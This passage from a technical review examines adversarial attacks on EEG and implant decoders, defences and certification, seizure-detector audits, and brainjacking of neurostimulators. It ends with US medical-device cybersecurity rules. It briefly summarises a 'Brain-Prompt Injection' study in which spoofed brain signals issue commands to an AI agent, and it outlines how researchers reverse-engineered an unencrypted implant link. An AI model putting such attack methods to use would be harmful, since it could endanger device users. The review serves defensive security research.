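Jia and colleagues report that later work by Gunawardena and colleagues combined detection with adversarial training and made decoders more robust to black-box attacks. Sayah Ben Aissa, Kerrache and colleagues, in *Adversarial resilience in EEG-based BCI systems*, built a single network that both detects adversarial EEG and classifies it. Chowdhury and Hossain cite an accuracy of 99.92% under FGSM for a network of this kind on the nine-person motor-imagery data. Decoders in the studies described earlier scored between about 50% and 75% on clean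 trials from the same people, so such a high figure needs explaining before anyone relies on it.

An attacker who knows about the detector has a harder problem, but it is the same kind of problem. If d(x) is the detector's suspicion score and τ is the level at which it raises an alarm, the attacker now needs a small δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and d(x + δ) < τ.

Chen and Wu designed their attacks to fool only the decoder, so their results don't show whether such a δ is hard to find. In a 2017 paper that Chen and Wu cite, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors for image classifiers by designing attacks with the detectors in mind. No comparable test on EEG has yet shown detection to work better, so developers should assume that it stops only attackers who are unaware of it.

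Detection can also make a BCI harder to use. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of genuine trials, and one trial in a thousand is an attack. Only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and the user would have to repeat one command in 20. An attacker could also trigger the alarm on purpose to make the BCI unusable.

### How hard each defence was tested

Security researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer knows the defence and builds the attack around it. The last column of the table shows whether the tests used adaptive attacks.

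| Defence | Protection found | Attacks tested | Cost | Adaptive attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on aligned data | White-box accuracy up from 10% to 20% (six movements) and 67% to 73% (event-related) | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, RayS, Square | Up to 10 points of clean accuracy; extra computing in training | Partly: white-box attacks used the defended model's gradient |
| SAFE | White-box accuracy of 28% and 75% on the same tasks; almost no loss to black-box attacks | The same five | Needs several trials at once | Partly, as above |
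| 8-bit or pruned decoder | None; slightly weaker transfer after pruning | FGSM, PGD, transfer | Little accuracy, unless pruning goes too far | Yes, for rounding |
| Lightweight network | Unclear | FGSM | Ten networks per decision | No |
| Detector | Flags many attacks, fewer of the black-box ones | White-box and black-box | Rejected genuine trials | No |

Adversarial training has the best evidence partly because it is easy to test fairly. The defence is in the decoder's own parameters, so a white-box attack on the finished decoder takes it into account. An attacker has to account for a detector or a rounding step separately, so a standard attack may fail against it even if an attack designed for it could succeed.

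Developers increasingly build decoders on public foundation models. According to *SW-ProxyCE*, the robustness of these models remained largely unexplored in August 2026. Adversarial training of such large models needs at least one extra gradient calculation per training step, and the earlier transfer tests showed that fine-tuning alone does not reliably protect them.

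## How robustness is audited and certified

An attacker needs only one harmful perturbation, and a test covers only the ones that the testers try. Researchers approach the problem from two sides. In an audit, they attack the decoder as hard as they can, and the accuracy that remains is an upper limit on its true robustness. A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change a particular output, and the share of trials that are both correct and certified is a lower limit:

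certified accuracy ≤ true accuracy under the worst attack ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried.

For EEG decoders the two limits are still far apart.

### Why surviving a weak attack proves little

Suppose a system fails on one random input in a billion. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding that failure, but an attacker searches for it directly.

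Carlini and colleagues advise against relying only on FGSM, a one-step attack whose inventors wanted to illustrate how neural networks behave, not to build a strong attack. Training can curve the loss surface around each example so that this single step misses harmful perturbations that still exist nearby.

Defences for image classifiers have often failed in this way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from a leading conference. Seven of them interfered with the gradient, and better attacks cut the accuracy of six of those to between 0% and 9%. Standard adversarial training, one of the other two, kept 47% accuracy. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) described successful attacks on 13 more defences, although their developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for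 the specific defence. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, still describes a field in which many defences failed once someone improved the attack.

### Signs that a gradient hides the weakness

Rounding can cause gradient masking in decoders. Athalye and colleagues also traced the problem to randomness in the model and to very long computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. They listed five warning signs, each a result that should be impossible if the attack is working properly.

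| Comparison | Expected result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Many small steps or one large step | Many steps do more damage | One step does more |
| Full knowledge of the model or none | Full knowledge does more damage | Attacks without it do more |
| Larger or smaller budget | A larger budget does more damage | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Unlimited budget | Every trial fails | Some trials survive |
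| Random search or gradient | Random search finds nothing that the gradient missed | Random search finds errors |

Rehman and Shafique's study of compressed decoders passes the first check, because the many-step attack did at least as much damage as FGSM at all four budgets. Jia and colleagues' defence, SAFE, passes the second, because its average accuracy was lower under white-box attack than under black-box attack on both tasks in their step-by-step comparison.

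Chowdhury and Hossain's lightweight network kept its accuracy above 99.9% as the attack budget rose to 0.5, which can't be its true robustness. They scaled every pixel of their spectrograms to between 0 and 1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 on that scale could set every pixel to 0.5. All the images would then be the same grey, and a decoder choosing among four equally common classes could be right at most 25% of the time.

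### The rules of Carlini and colleagues

Carlini and colleagues start with the threat model, because without one no experiment could prove a defence wrong. The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography called Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out from the system's outputs.

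The testers should then ask which attack could defeat this particular defence, and try it. Standard attacks with default settings aren't enough, because their designers tuned them against other models. Testers should also:

- increase the budget until the decoder fails, and report the whole curve;
- double the number of steps and check that the attack does no more damage;
- include attacks that use only the model's scores, only its final label, or a substitute model;
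- use attacks that differ from each other and from the one used in training;
- remove the parts of a combined defence one at a time.

They should also combine the results trial by trial. Suppose one attack fools 30% of trials and another fools a different 30%. Reported separately, each leaves the decoder with 70% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both leaves it with 40%. If s(a, i) is 1 when the decoder is right on trial i under attack a, and 0 otherwise, the figure to report is

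(1/n) Σᵢ minₐ s(a, i),

which counts a trial only if it survives every attack.

Carlini and colleagues warn against using the list to pass or fail a defence, because a worthless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences they knew of did not.

### When the test set contains familiar people

Even a strong attack gives a misleading result if the test data resemble the training data too closely. EEG researchers often cut a long recording into windows of a few seconds and treat each window as a separate example. If they divide the windows at random, the same people end up in both the training and test sets. Windows from one person are more alike than windows from different people, so a model can recognise the person and repeat the label it learned for them.

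Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* by training the same networks with both kinds of split. Aggul (2026) made a similar comparison in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, using a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Chance accuracy is 50% throughout, and Aggul's figures are balanced accuracy.

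| Task | People | Windows split at random | People kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or memory complaints only (Brookshire) | 98 | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Seizure or no seizure (Brookshire) | 14 | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Attention deficit disorder or none (Aggul) | 121 | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Parkinson's disease or none (Aggul) | 149 | 92.0% | 56.2% |

The seizure score fell least, probably because each patient's recording contains both labels, so a model can't predict the label just by recognising the patient. Brookshire and colleagues also reviewed 63 studies that used deep learning to detect disorders from EEG, and only 17 had clearly avoided using the same person's data for both training and testing.

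How the data are split into training and test sets can also change which model looks best. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* used recordings of 121 children. When no child appeared in both the training and test sets, older methods lost more than 24 points, while a compact neural network still reached 72.7%.

A decoder calibrated for one user is a partial exception to the rule of testing on people not seen in training. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025), which compared more than 100,000 trained models, accepts training and testing on the same person for BCIs. But trials recorded close together share slow drifts, electrode contact and the person's state of mind, so *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends holding out whole blocks or sessions. It also warns against choosing features or channels before the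 split, because that lets information from the test set into training.

Leakage between training and test data can exaggerate the drop in accuracy under attack by inflating clean accuracy, but after adversarial training it could also raise accuracy under attack. Adversarial training teaches the decoder to correctly classify a region around each training trial, and a test trial recorded seconds later may lie close to that region. Chowdhury and Hossain divided their data into ten parts and trained ten networks, each on nine of the parts. If they tested the combined networks on the same ten parts, each test trial had already been used to train nine of the networks.

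### The Lipschitz certificate

A Lipschitz certificate limits how strongly a decoder can amplify a change in its input. Let F(x) be the list of class scores for trial x, and let ‖·‖ be the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. The decoder has Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for every trial x and every change δ.

An input change of size ε therefore moves the scores by at most Lε. That doesn't yet protect the command, which depends on which score is highest. Let m be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next. A movement of length d closes the gap fastest by lowering the top score and raising the runner-up by the same amount, which narrows it by √2 × d. The command is therefore safe if

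m > √2 × Lε.

An invented wheelchair decoder scores "left" at 2.0 and "right" at 1.2, a margin of 0.8. Its Lipschitz constant is L = 40 and the attack budget is ε = 0.25, so the bound allows the scores to move by up to 10. An attack lowers "left" to 1.4 and raises "right" to 1.8, and the wheelchair turns the wrong way. The scores moved by only 0.85, so the bound held but was too loose to rule out the error. The trial would not have been certified, because the margin test requires a margin of 14.1. If L had been 2, the required margin would have been 0.71, the trial would have been certified, and this attack would have been impossible.

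L is often far too large because the method that takes the least computation is to multiply the constants of the network's layers. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the product is over a million, while the true constant is still 1.

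Most EEG attack studies limit the change to each number separately, but this certificate limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Changing every number in a 5,632-number trial by 0.05 gives a length of 3.75, so a certificate for a length of 0.05 covers only far smaller changes.

### The July 2026 certificate study

Bindra tested such a bound on the nine-person motor-imagery dataset, calculating the constant by multiplying the layers' bounds. The output bound held for all nine people at every budget, but a many-step attack at ε = 0.25 still reduced EEGNet's accuracy from 59.4% to 33.7%. This is a drop of 25.7 percentage points, or 43% of the original accuracy, though the abstract reports it as 25.7%.

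Bindra concludes that a certificate can pass while the decoder fails. This is true of the output bound, but the experiment was almost certain to show it, because if L is a valid constant, the bound holds for any network, even one with random parameters. A pass is therefore not evidence that this decoder is safe.

Bindra also ran the stricter margin test, which certified no trial at any nonzero budget. An uncertified trial isn't necessarily vulnerable, however. At ε = 0.05, EEGNet still classified 54% of trials correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy at that budget lies between 0% and 54%.

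The certificate in Bindra's study was too loose to be informative, as Bindra acknowledges, but this does not show that certificates fail. It would be a mistake to present the output bound as evidence of safety. A manufacturer could truthfully state that its decoder's output bound held at ε = 0.25, and a buyer might take that to mean that the commands were safe. Bindra's recommendation to report certificates alongside attacks is sound for that reason. The relation between the study's two budgets is also unclear, because Bindra checked the bound with random changes limited in total length but does not say whether the attack's budget used the same measure.

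### Certificates that might say more

Bindra suggests replacing the single constant for the whole network with tighter estimates around real recordings. Brau and colleagues describe building networks from layers that can't amplify changes, so that L is at most 1, and training them to produce large margins. The certificate then needs no calculation beyond the decoder's normal one, so in principle a BCI could compute it for every command.

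Randomized smoothing works with any decoder. The program makes many copies of a trial, adds different random noise to each, and takes the decoder's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer appears with probability p, no change with a total length below

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the proof. With p = 0.98, the protected length is about twice σ. The program has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, and running the decoder many times slows each command.

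Smoothing is hard to apply to EEG because EEG decoders tolerate noise poorly. In Bindra's stress tests, moderate random noise lowered EEGNet's accuracy by 16 points, though training on noisy data might reduce the drop.

Verification programs can check a network's robustness exactly, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the network grows. A certificate also guarantees only that the decoder's output is stable, and Brau and colleagues note that this holds even when the output is confidently wrong.

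### RobustSeiz, an audit of seizure detectors

In *RobustSeiz*, published in September 2026, researchers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran tested four trained seizure detectors on recordings from three public datasets. The detectors were SeizureTransformer, which has 44 million parameters; EEGNet, which has 1,649; EEGWaveNet, which takes a majority vote among five networks; and EventNet, which predicts the centre and length of each seizure. The team didn't test a detector on any dataset that it had trained on or whose electrode arrangement it couldn't use, which left eight pairs of detector and dataset.

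The audit tested 36 changes to the input signals. Seventeen imitated differences in equipment, such as other filter settings, lost electrodes or poor electrode contact. Thirteen added noise or artifacts, such as mains hum, or applied a filter meant to remove it. Six were FGSM attacks with full knowledge of the model, three meant to provoke alarms and three to suppress them.

The score is F1, which combines sensitivity, the share of seizures detected, with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

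F1 = 2 × sensitivity × precision / (sensitivity + precision).

The last column counts the changes that lowered F1 by at least 0.02 and by more than the variation between patients could explain.

| Detector | Recordings | Clean F1 | Worst F1, equipment or noise | Worst F1, attack | Harmful changes, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | Temple, 43 people | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 12 |
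| EEGNet | Temple | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 13 |
| EEGWaveNet | Temple | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 7 |
| EventNet | Temple | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 16 |
| EEGNet | Siena, 14 people | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 21 |
| EEGWaveNet | Siena | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 3 |
| EventNet | Siena | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 10 |
| EEGNet | CHB-MIT, 23 children | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 7 |

Two-thirds of the attacks were harmful, compared with a quarter of the equipment changes and just over a fifth of the noise changes. An attack that altered each channel by 5% of its standard deviation cut EEGNet's sensitivity on the Temple recordings from 58% to 2%. Attacks meant to trigger false alarms increased them up to 34-fold.

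Among the ordinary faults, slow noise from poor electrode contact was the worst. At its strongest, it reduced SeizureTransformer's sensitivity from 57% to 6% and EEGNet's from 58% to 3%. False alarms also fell, to 4% of their usual rate, so staff on a ward might think the patient was having a quiet day. Both detectors divide each channel by its standard deviation. If the noise has standard deviation σₙ and the EEG σₛ, this shrinks the EEG by a factor of

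1 / √(1 + σₙ²/σₛ²).

Later filters remove most of the slow noise but don't restore the EEG to its original size. The researchers recommend filtering before rescaling.

The detectors caught some seizures up to 62 seconds later than before. Doctors treat a convulsive seizure that lasts five minutes as an emergency, so a 62-second delay uses up about a fifth of that time. The detectors' own confidence was a poor warning sign. The researchers ran two of the detectors several times with parts of the network switched off at random and checked whether the answers agreed. Agreement fell in only 13 of 53 harmful cases and rose in 23.

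EventNet had the best clean score but was also among the easier detectors to degrade. EEGWaveNet appears robust partly because its clean scores were low, which left little room for them to fall. Its majority vote also has no usable gradient, and the researchers suspect that this masked its weakness. They postponed many-step attacks because of the computation required. They simulated equipment faults with mathematical models rather than using recordings of real failures.

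### What a convincing report would contain

The RobustSeiz team proposes a checklist for seizure detectors. Together with Carlini and colleagues' rules and the evidence on leakage, it suggests what a manufacturer or research team should report for any neural decoder, whatever official tests also require:

1. A threat model that includes the attacker's knowledge and point of entry, with the budget in microvolts as well as standard deviations.
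2. The people and sessions used for training and for testing, with results for each person. Thousands of windows don't make up for having few people. Aggul had 15,014 windows from 121 children, but the best model's balanced accuracy could still plausibly have been anywhere from 66% to 80%.
3. Accuracy without an attack, with and without the defence, and the number of genuine trials that the system rejects.
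4. Accuracy at increasing budgets until the decoder fails, under several kinds of attack, including one designed against the defence.
5. The share of trials that are correct and pass the margin test at the same budgets, even if it is zero.
6. Results for random noise of the same size and for ordinary equipment faults.
7. The kind of error, such as missed seizures, false alarms or late detection, and whether the decoder's confidence falls when it fails.
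8. The code and the trained model.

Publishing a model saves other researchers from rebuilding it before they test it. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they tested as attacking them. But a decoder trained on patients' recordings may reveal private information about them, so a hospital may have good reason not to publish it. The hospital could instead give independent testers confidential access to the model and let them publish their findings.

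## When the decoder drives a device or stimulates the brain

Offline tests leave out the closed loop, in which a decoder's output affects its next input. That feedback can make an attack more or less harmful than its offline error rate suggests.

### What a user can correct

In a closed loop, as Zhou and Basu (2025) describe it, people see the effect of the decoder's output and try to correct it. Suppose a cursor is n steps from its target. Each command moves it one step, towards the target with probability p and away from it otherwise, and the user keeps aiming at the target from wherever the cursor has ended up. If p is above one half, the average number of commands needed is

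n / (2p − 1).

A cursor needs about 13 commands to reach a target ten steps away at 90% accuracy and 17 at 80%, a difference the user would hardly notice. It needs 50 commands at 60% and 100 at 55%, so losing five points doubles the number of commands. At 50% the cursor only wanders, and below that it tends to drift away from the target. An offline drop in accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the decoder's starting accuracy.

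The formula assumes that errors are independent, and those an attacker causes need not be. But a consistent error can be easier to handle than a random one. A user who noticed that left and right were always reversed could learn to imagine the opposite movement. Someone steering a cursor can also compensate for a steady sideways push.

Such corrections depend on the user seeing the error in time. Meng and colleagues' attack on drowsiness estimates, described earlier, also pushed every estimate the same way, but a driver does not use that estimate to steer and would not notice the shift. Offline results overstate the danger most when errors are visible, reversible and slow to do harm, as when a user moves a cursor on a screen. They understate it when a single error can cause serious harm, when nobody notices the error, or when the user's frustration leads to more errors.

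The seven players in Upadhayay and Behzadan's flicker experiment could see the errors, but their scores in the full game still fell by about half. Zhou and Basu note that a decoder's best settings differ between open-loop use and closed-loop use, where the user gets feedback, so a defence tuned on stored trials may not suit a person using the device.

### A hijacked game

Every four years, the university ETH Zurich organises CYBATHLON, a competition for people with disabilities who use assistive technology. In its BCI race, competitors who are paralysed in all four limbs control a computer game with their brain signals. In September 2026, *NERVE Attacks* targeted the 2024 game, whose three tasks are moving a cursor, steering a wheelchair, and operating an ice machine with a robotic arm.

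Madhavapeddy reports that the team hijacked all three tasks in about eight seconds by replaying recorded EEG, replaying altered versions of it, and supplying synthetic EEG. In the ice-machine task, a single misclassification tipped the robotic arm over.

Unlike the offline studies, the demonstration followed the attack through to the resulting action. Madhavapeddy does not report anyone using the BCI during the attack, and none of the three methods needs a user. The demonstration is therefore evidence about running software, not about a person trying to keep control. A competitor might have resisted, but no later command would have undone the robotic arm's fall. The MIT team's takeovers of a keyboard and a drone also reached a working application, but they too provide little evidence of how well a determined user could resist.

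### Faults without an attacker

Decoders of implanted electrodes also fail without an attack, because electrodes shift slightly, scar tissue grows around them, and neurons change how they fire. Nallani and Shah (2025), in *Dual-Timescale Hebbian Accumulators for Online Spiking Neural Network Decoding*, simulated three such faults with 96 artificial neurons, each of which fired fastest for one direction of movement. A formula replaced the user and always aimed from the cursor's current position towards the target. Each reach could last at most three seconds.

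After 150 reaches, the researchers silenced 90% of the neurons, narrowed their firing range, or changed their preferred directions. Before the fault, all four decoders reached the target in under 0.3 seconds on average. Afterwards, two neural networks with fixed parameters took more than 1.5 seconds. A Kalman filter, the classical method used in many implant trials, also got much worse when the neurons drifted or changed direction. The fourth decoder, which adjusted its parameters at every time step, nearly recovered its original speed within 15 to 20 reaches.

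The adapting decoder received the correct velocity at every step of the simulation, which an implant can't supply, so the decoder's recovery is probably overstated. The simulated user never learned, whereas a real person might have partly adapted to the altered mapping, which would have made the fixed decoders look better. A fault in 90% of the neurons is also severe, and Nallani and Shah write that their method still needs validation on long-term recordings.

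No one has run a deliberate attack in the same simulation, so we can't tell which of the two kinds of failure is worse for implants. In RobustSeiz, the audit of scalp seizure detectors, poor electrode contact sometimes did almost as much damage as an attack. A sudden loss of control is therefore weak evidence of an attack, although only an attacker can choose when it happens.

### Decoders that retrain themselves

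The usual remedy for drift is recalibration, which requires the user to stop and repeat set tasks, often with a technician's help (Tang, 2026, *Test-Time Adaptation of Spiking Neural Networks for Intracortical Neural Decoding*). Tang's method instead adapts the decoder using unlabelled signals. It compares the network's internal activity on a new day with its activity on the day of training, and adjusts fewer than 9% of the parameters until the two are similar.

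Tang tested this offline on recordings from one monkey's reaching movements. In the table, an R² score of 1 means the decoder predicted the hand's velocity perfectly, 0 means it did no better than always predicting the average velocity, and a negative score means it did worse.

| Session | Fixed decoder | Adapting decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 (training) | 0.59 | – |
| Day 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Day 8 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
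| Day 12 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Day 19 | −0.26 | 0.32 |
| Day 22 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Average of all ten later sessions | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The fixed decoder was almost useless a day later. Adaptation recovered over half of the original score on average, but it recovered nothing on day 8, when an older adaptive method also failed. Tang warns that such a method can "fail silently", making confident but wrong predictions. Tang proposes two checks before adaptation starts. One compares the correlations between channels on the two days, and the other measures how far the main patterns of activity have rotated.

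A decoder that adjusts itself also trains on any false signal it receives, as in a poisoning attack, so the harm could continue after the signal stops, which would not happen with a fixed decoder. Neither Tang nor Nallani and Shah tested for this lasting effect.

Zhou and Basu's decoder learns from less information, only whether its last output was right or wrong. One possible source of this feedback in daily use is the brain's own error-related response, but Zhang and Wu's attacks also fooled decoders of that response. If a decoder learned from it, the response would need as much protection as the command signal.

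### Stimulation that depends on detection

Some implants decode brain activity in order to decide when to stimulate. In responsive stimulation for epilepsy, electrodes near the source of the seizures record continuously, and the implant sends brief pulses when it detects a pattern that the clinician has selected. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) for Parkinson's disease traditionally delivers constant pulses. Adaptive DBS raises or lowers them according to a brain rhythm that tracks the patient's symptoms. In both treatments the detector's errors reach the patient directly:

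| Treatment | Missed or underestimated signal | False or overestimated signal |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive stimulation for epilepsy | A seizure develops without treatment | Unneeded pulses and a shorter battery life |
| Adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease | Too little stimulation; stiffness and slowness return | Too much stimulation; side effects such as involuntary movements or slurred speech |

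In epilepsy, missing a seizure is usually worse than a false detection. Clinicians tend to make the detector sensitive, so it already responds to many events that would never have become seizures, and one more false detection makes little difference. Interference that suppressed detection would stop the treatment with no visible sign until the next seizure.

In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) warn that altered data could lead an implant to take "an unnecessary corrective action", such as stimulating a neuron or causing an unwanted movement. Their threat model is hypothetical, and no experiment has measured how likely this scenario is.

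The user of a cursor can correct a decoder's mistakes, but a stimulator that regulates itself has no such outside check. A simplified model of adaptive DBS shows why this matters. Let d be the strength of the rhythm without treatment, u the stimulation, and g the amount by which each unit of stimulation weakens the rhythm, so that the true strength is b = d − gu. The implant measures b + e, where e is an error caused by a fault or an attacker. It sets u = k(b + e − b*), where b* is the target and k is how strongly it reacts. Solving the two equations gives

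b = [d + gk(b* − e)] / (1 + gk).

If gk = 4, a natural rise of 10 units in d raises the rhythm by only 2 units, because the extra stimulation cancels the rest. A measurement error of 10 units shifts the rhythm by 8, because the loop cannot correct errors in its own sensor. A larger k reduces the effect of changes in the illness but increases the effect of a false measurement.

### Brainjacking

An attacker may also bypass the detector and take over the stimulator. In *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) use "brainjacking" to mean the unauthorised control of another person's electronic brain implant. In deep brain stimulation, a pulse generator in the chest drives the electrodes. Clinicians adjust its settings wirelessly with a device called a programmer, and someone else could change them wirelessly too.

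In *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators* (2018), Marin, Singelée and colleagues used inexpensive equipment to work out the private protocol between a widely used commercial neurostimulator and its programmer. Elektor's *Scientists hack medical brain-computer interface* (2018) reports that the link had neither encryption nor authentication, so the team could read the implant's data and reprogram it. The researchers warned that a higher voltage could stop a patient from speaking or moving, damage the brain, or kill.

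The researchers did not name the device, and they had its programmer to study. They argued that an attacker without one would reach the same result more slowly, according to The Register's *Surprise! Wireless brain implants are insecure* (2018). The result is eight years old and concerns one product, so it can't show how secure current stimulators are. Schroder and colleagues cite an older survey of seven implant designs, including ones from Medtronic, NeuroPace and Neuralink, none of which supported encryption.

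Pugh and colleagues distinguish blind attacks, such as switching the stimulator off or overstimulating the tissue, from targeted ones that rely on knowledge of the patient. A targeted attack might worsen a tremor, cause pain, or weaken the patient's control over impulses. In one of their hypothetical cases, stimulation makes a patient hypersexual, so he uses it only at home. A hacker turns it on while he is in town, and he harasses someone and can't decide how far he is responsible. An attack on a movement BCI, by contrast, mostly deprives the user of a benefit.

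*Cyberattacks on Miniature Brain Implants to Disrupt Spontaneous Neural Signaling*, a 2020 simulation study, likewise concerns direct interference with neurons and involves no decoder. Direct interference and attacks on decoders need different defences. An implant that accepts settings only from an authenticated programmer resists brainjacking even if its decoder is fragile. As with headsets, though, authentication does not stop a false signal that enters through the electrodes.

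In 2018, Pugh and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, an attack on a DBS system was "currently hypothetical". They also wrote that BCIs had already been shown to be hackable in real-life settings, but they relied on an earlier ethics paper for this and described no patient. There appears to have been no documented attack on a patient's neural device since. That is only mildly reassuring, because many implants would keep no record that could help a doctor distinguish tampering from a fault or a worsening illness.

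### Decoders of implanted electrodes

No adversarial attack on a decoder for implanted electrodes or on a speech decoder turns up in preprints, though medical journals may have published some. Results on scalp EEG don't settle whether these decoders are vulnerable. Signals recorded inside the skull are cleaner, so a decoder may depend less on faint cues. But the decoders are often neural networks trained on very few people, and a wrong output can do more harm.

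*Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review, describes a speech decoder that kept about 90% accuracy on six commands for three months without recalibration, so signal drift does not always ruin a decoder quickly. Another speech decoder reached 47.5 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and produced its first output about a second after it detected an attempt to speak.

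At that speed, a listener may hear a wrong word before the user can react. Many speech decoders also pass their output through a language model, which picks likely sequences of words. The language model might repair scattered errors, but it might also turn a larger error into a fluent sentence that the listener has no reason to doubt. Nobody has tested which effect would dominate under attack.

Losing the device altogether is also a harm. Tu's October 2026 review, *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, lists the loss of functions that participants may depend on among the reported problems. Tu also finds that studies are small, sometimes share participants, and often lack complete long-term follow-up. With so little evidence about ordinary failures, it would be hard to recognise an unusual one.

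### Limits, confirmation and stop controls

Some safeguards restrict what a wrong output can do rather than trying to prevent one, so they work whether the cause is an attacker, a loose electrode or a temporary drop in the decoder's accuracy.

The simplest defense is an output limit. According to Pugh and colleagues, patients with DBS can adjust their own settings only within a range their clinician has set. A similar range can bound an adaptive stimulator. In the model above, a cap on u keeps a false measurement from driving stimulation past a known maximum, however large the error. The cap has to sit outside the part of the system that an attacker can reprogram, or brainjacking would remove it. A cap doesn't stop a false signal from holding stimulation too low, so the range also needs a floor.

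For a vehicle, the equivalent is a speed limit. EEGNet's motor-imagery decoding used EEG from up to 2.5 seconds after the cue. With that delay, a wheelchair moving at 1.2 metres per second would travel three metres before a decoded "stop" could take effect, and one limited to 0.4 metres per second would travel one metre. If the decoder is under attack, the stop command may never register. The stop control therefore has to work without the decoder, such as a switch that the user can still operate or a button for a carer. People with no reliable movement would depend on the carer.

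Confirmation steps require the user to approve a command before the system acts. *Brain-Prompt Injection* (Tai, 2026) tested them offline on 5,400 recorded trials of real and imagined hand movements, sending the decoded commands to an AI agent whose actions were harmless stand-ins. Requiring two decoders to agree gave no protection against an attacker who knew both, since both decoded the same altered signal. A separately recorded confirmation signal did help, but the strictest setting blocked 85% of genuine commands along with every false one. A looser setting let through 45% of genuine commands and 12% of false ones.

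The protection disappeared when the attacker could also alter the confirmation signal. Tai concludes that confirmation reduces risk but doesn't prove what the user intended. Confirmation also takes too much time or effort for some uses. It is reasonable for a bank transfer, but a person can't approve each small movement of a robotic arm, and there is no time to ask for approval during a seizure.

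When there is no time to ask, the system needs a fallback mode, a simpler state that it enters when its input looks wrong. An adaptive stimulator could return to the constant settings that the clinician chose, a wheelchair could stop, and a speller could switch to a slower method with more repetitions. Tang's checks on whether a new session resembles the old one could trigger this mode. The right fallback differs between devices. Stopping is safe for a wheelchair in a living room but less safe on a road crossing, and stopping stimulation is harmful for a patient who relies on it.

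Recovery matters as much as the fallback. Schroder and colleagues point out that most medical devices are outside the body or easy to reset, while a disabled brain implant may need surgery. They recommend updates that don't require an operation, strong authentication for software changes, encrypted data and as few network connections as possible. Marin and colleagues propose requiring a programmer to touch the patient's skin for several seconds before the implant responds, which would keep out a distant attacker. They also suggest generating encryption keys from the patient's physiological signals, because the implant has no room for a dedicated random number generator.

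There seem to be no published tests of stop controls or fallback modes during an attack. A useful test would put a volunteer in control of a simulated wheelchair, interfere with the decoder without warning, and measure how far the chair travels before it stops.

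## Regulation and security testing before approval

A manufacturer's duty to test a decoder against attackers depends first on whether the law treats the product as a medical device. In the United States, the product's intended use determines this. An EEG headset sold for diagnosing epilepsy is a medical device, but the same headset sold for relaxation may not be.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and reviews most higher-risk devices before they go on sale. Schroder and colleagues place BCIs in Class III, the highest, and Wilkins, Coffin and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the gap*, expect implanted BCIs to stay there. But some BCIs are in a lower class. In 2021 the FDA authorised, through a route for new devices of low to moderate risk, a device that uses scalp EEG to help stroke patients move a hand.

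### What US law requires

Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect in March 2023 and applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyberattack. Under the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a Bluetooth radio, the magnetic link between an implant and its programmer, or a USB port that only a technician uses is enough to meet the internet condition, so almost any modern implant is a cyber device.

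The manufacturer of a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, with a procedure for disclosing them. It must release updates and maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure. It must also supply a software bill of materials, a list of every commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software component in the device.

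Section 524B doesn't mention machine learning. The FDA could ask for an adversarial test of a decoder as part of "reasonable assurance", but the section doesn't require it to.

### What the FDA recommends

*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* explains how to meet these duties. The current version, dated 3 February 2026, replaced one from June 2025. According to RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance*, the FDA used its procedure for minor revisions, partly to match a new rule on quality management. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the law. It mentions AI only in passing, as one of the technologies to which its general security objectives apply.

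A separate guidance document from 2021 covers implanted BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation. Wilkins and colleagues report that it calls for risk management and cybersecurity assessment alongside bench tests, animal studies and clinical trials. Epilepsy implants fall outside its stated scope.

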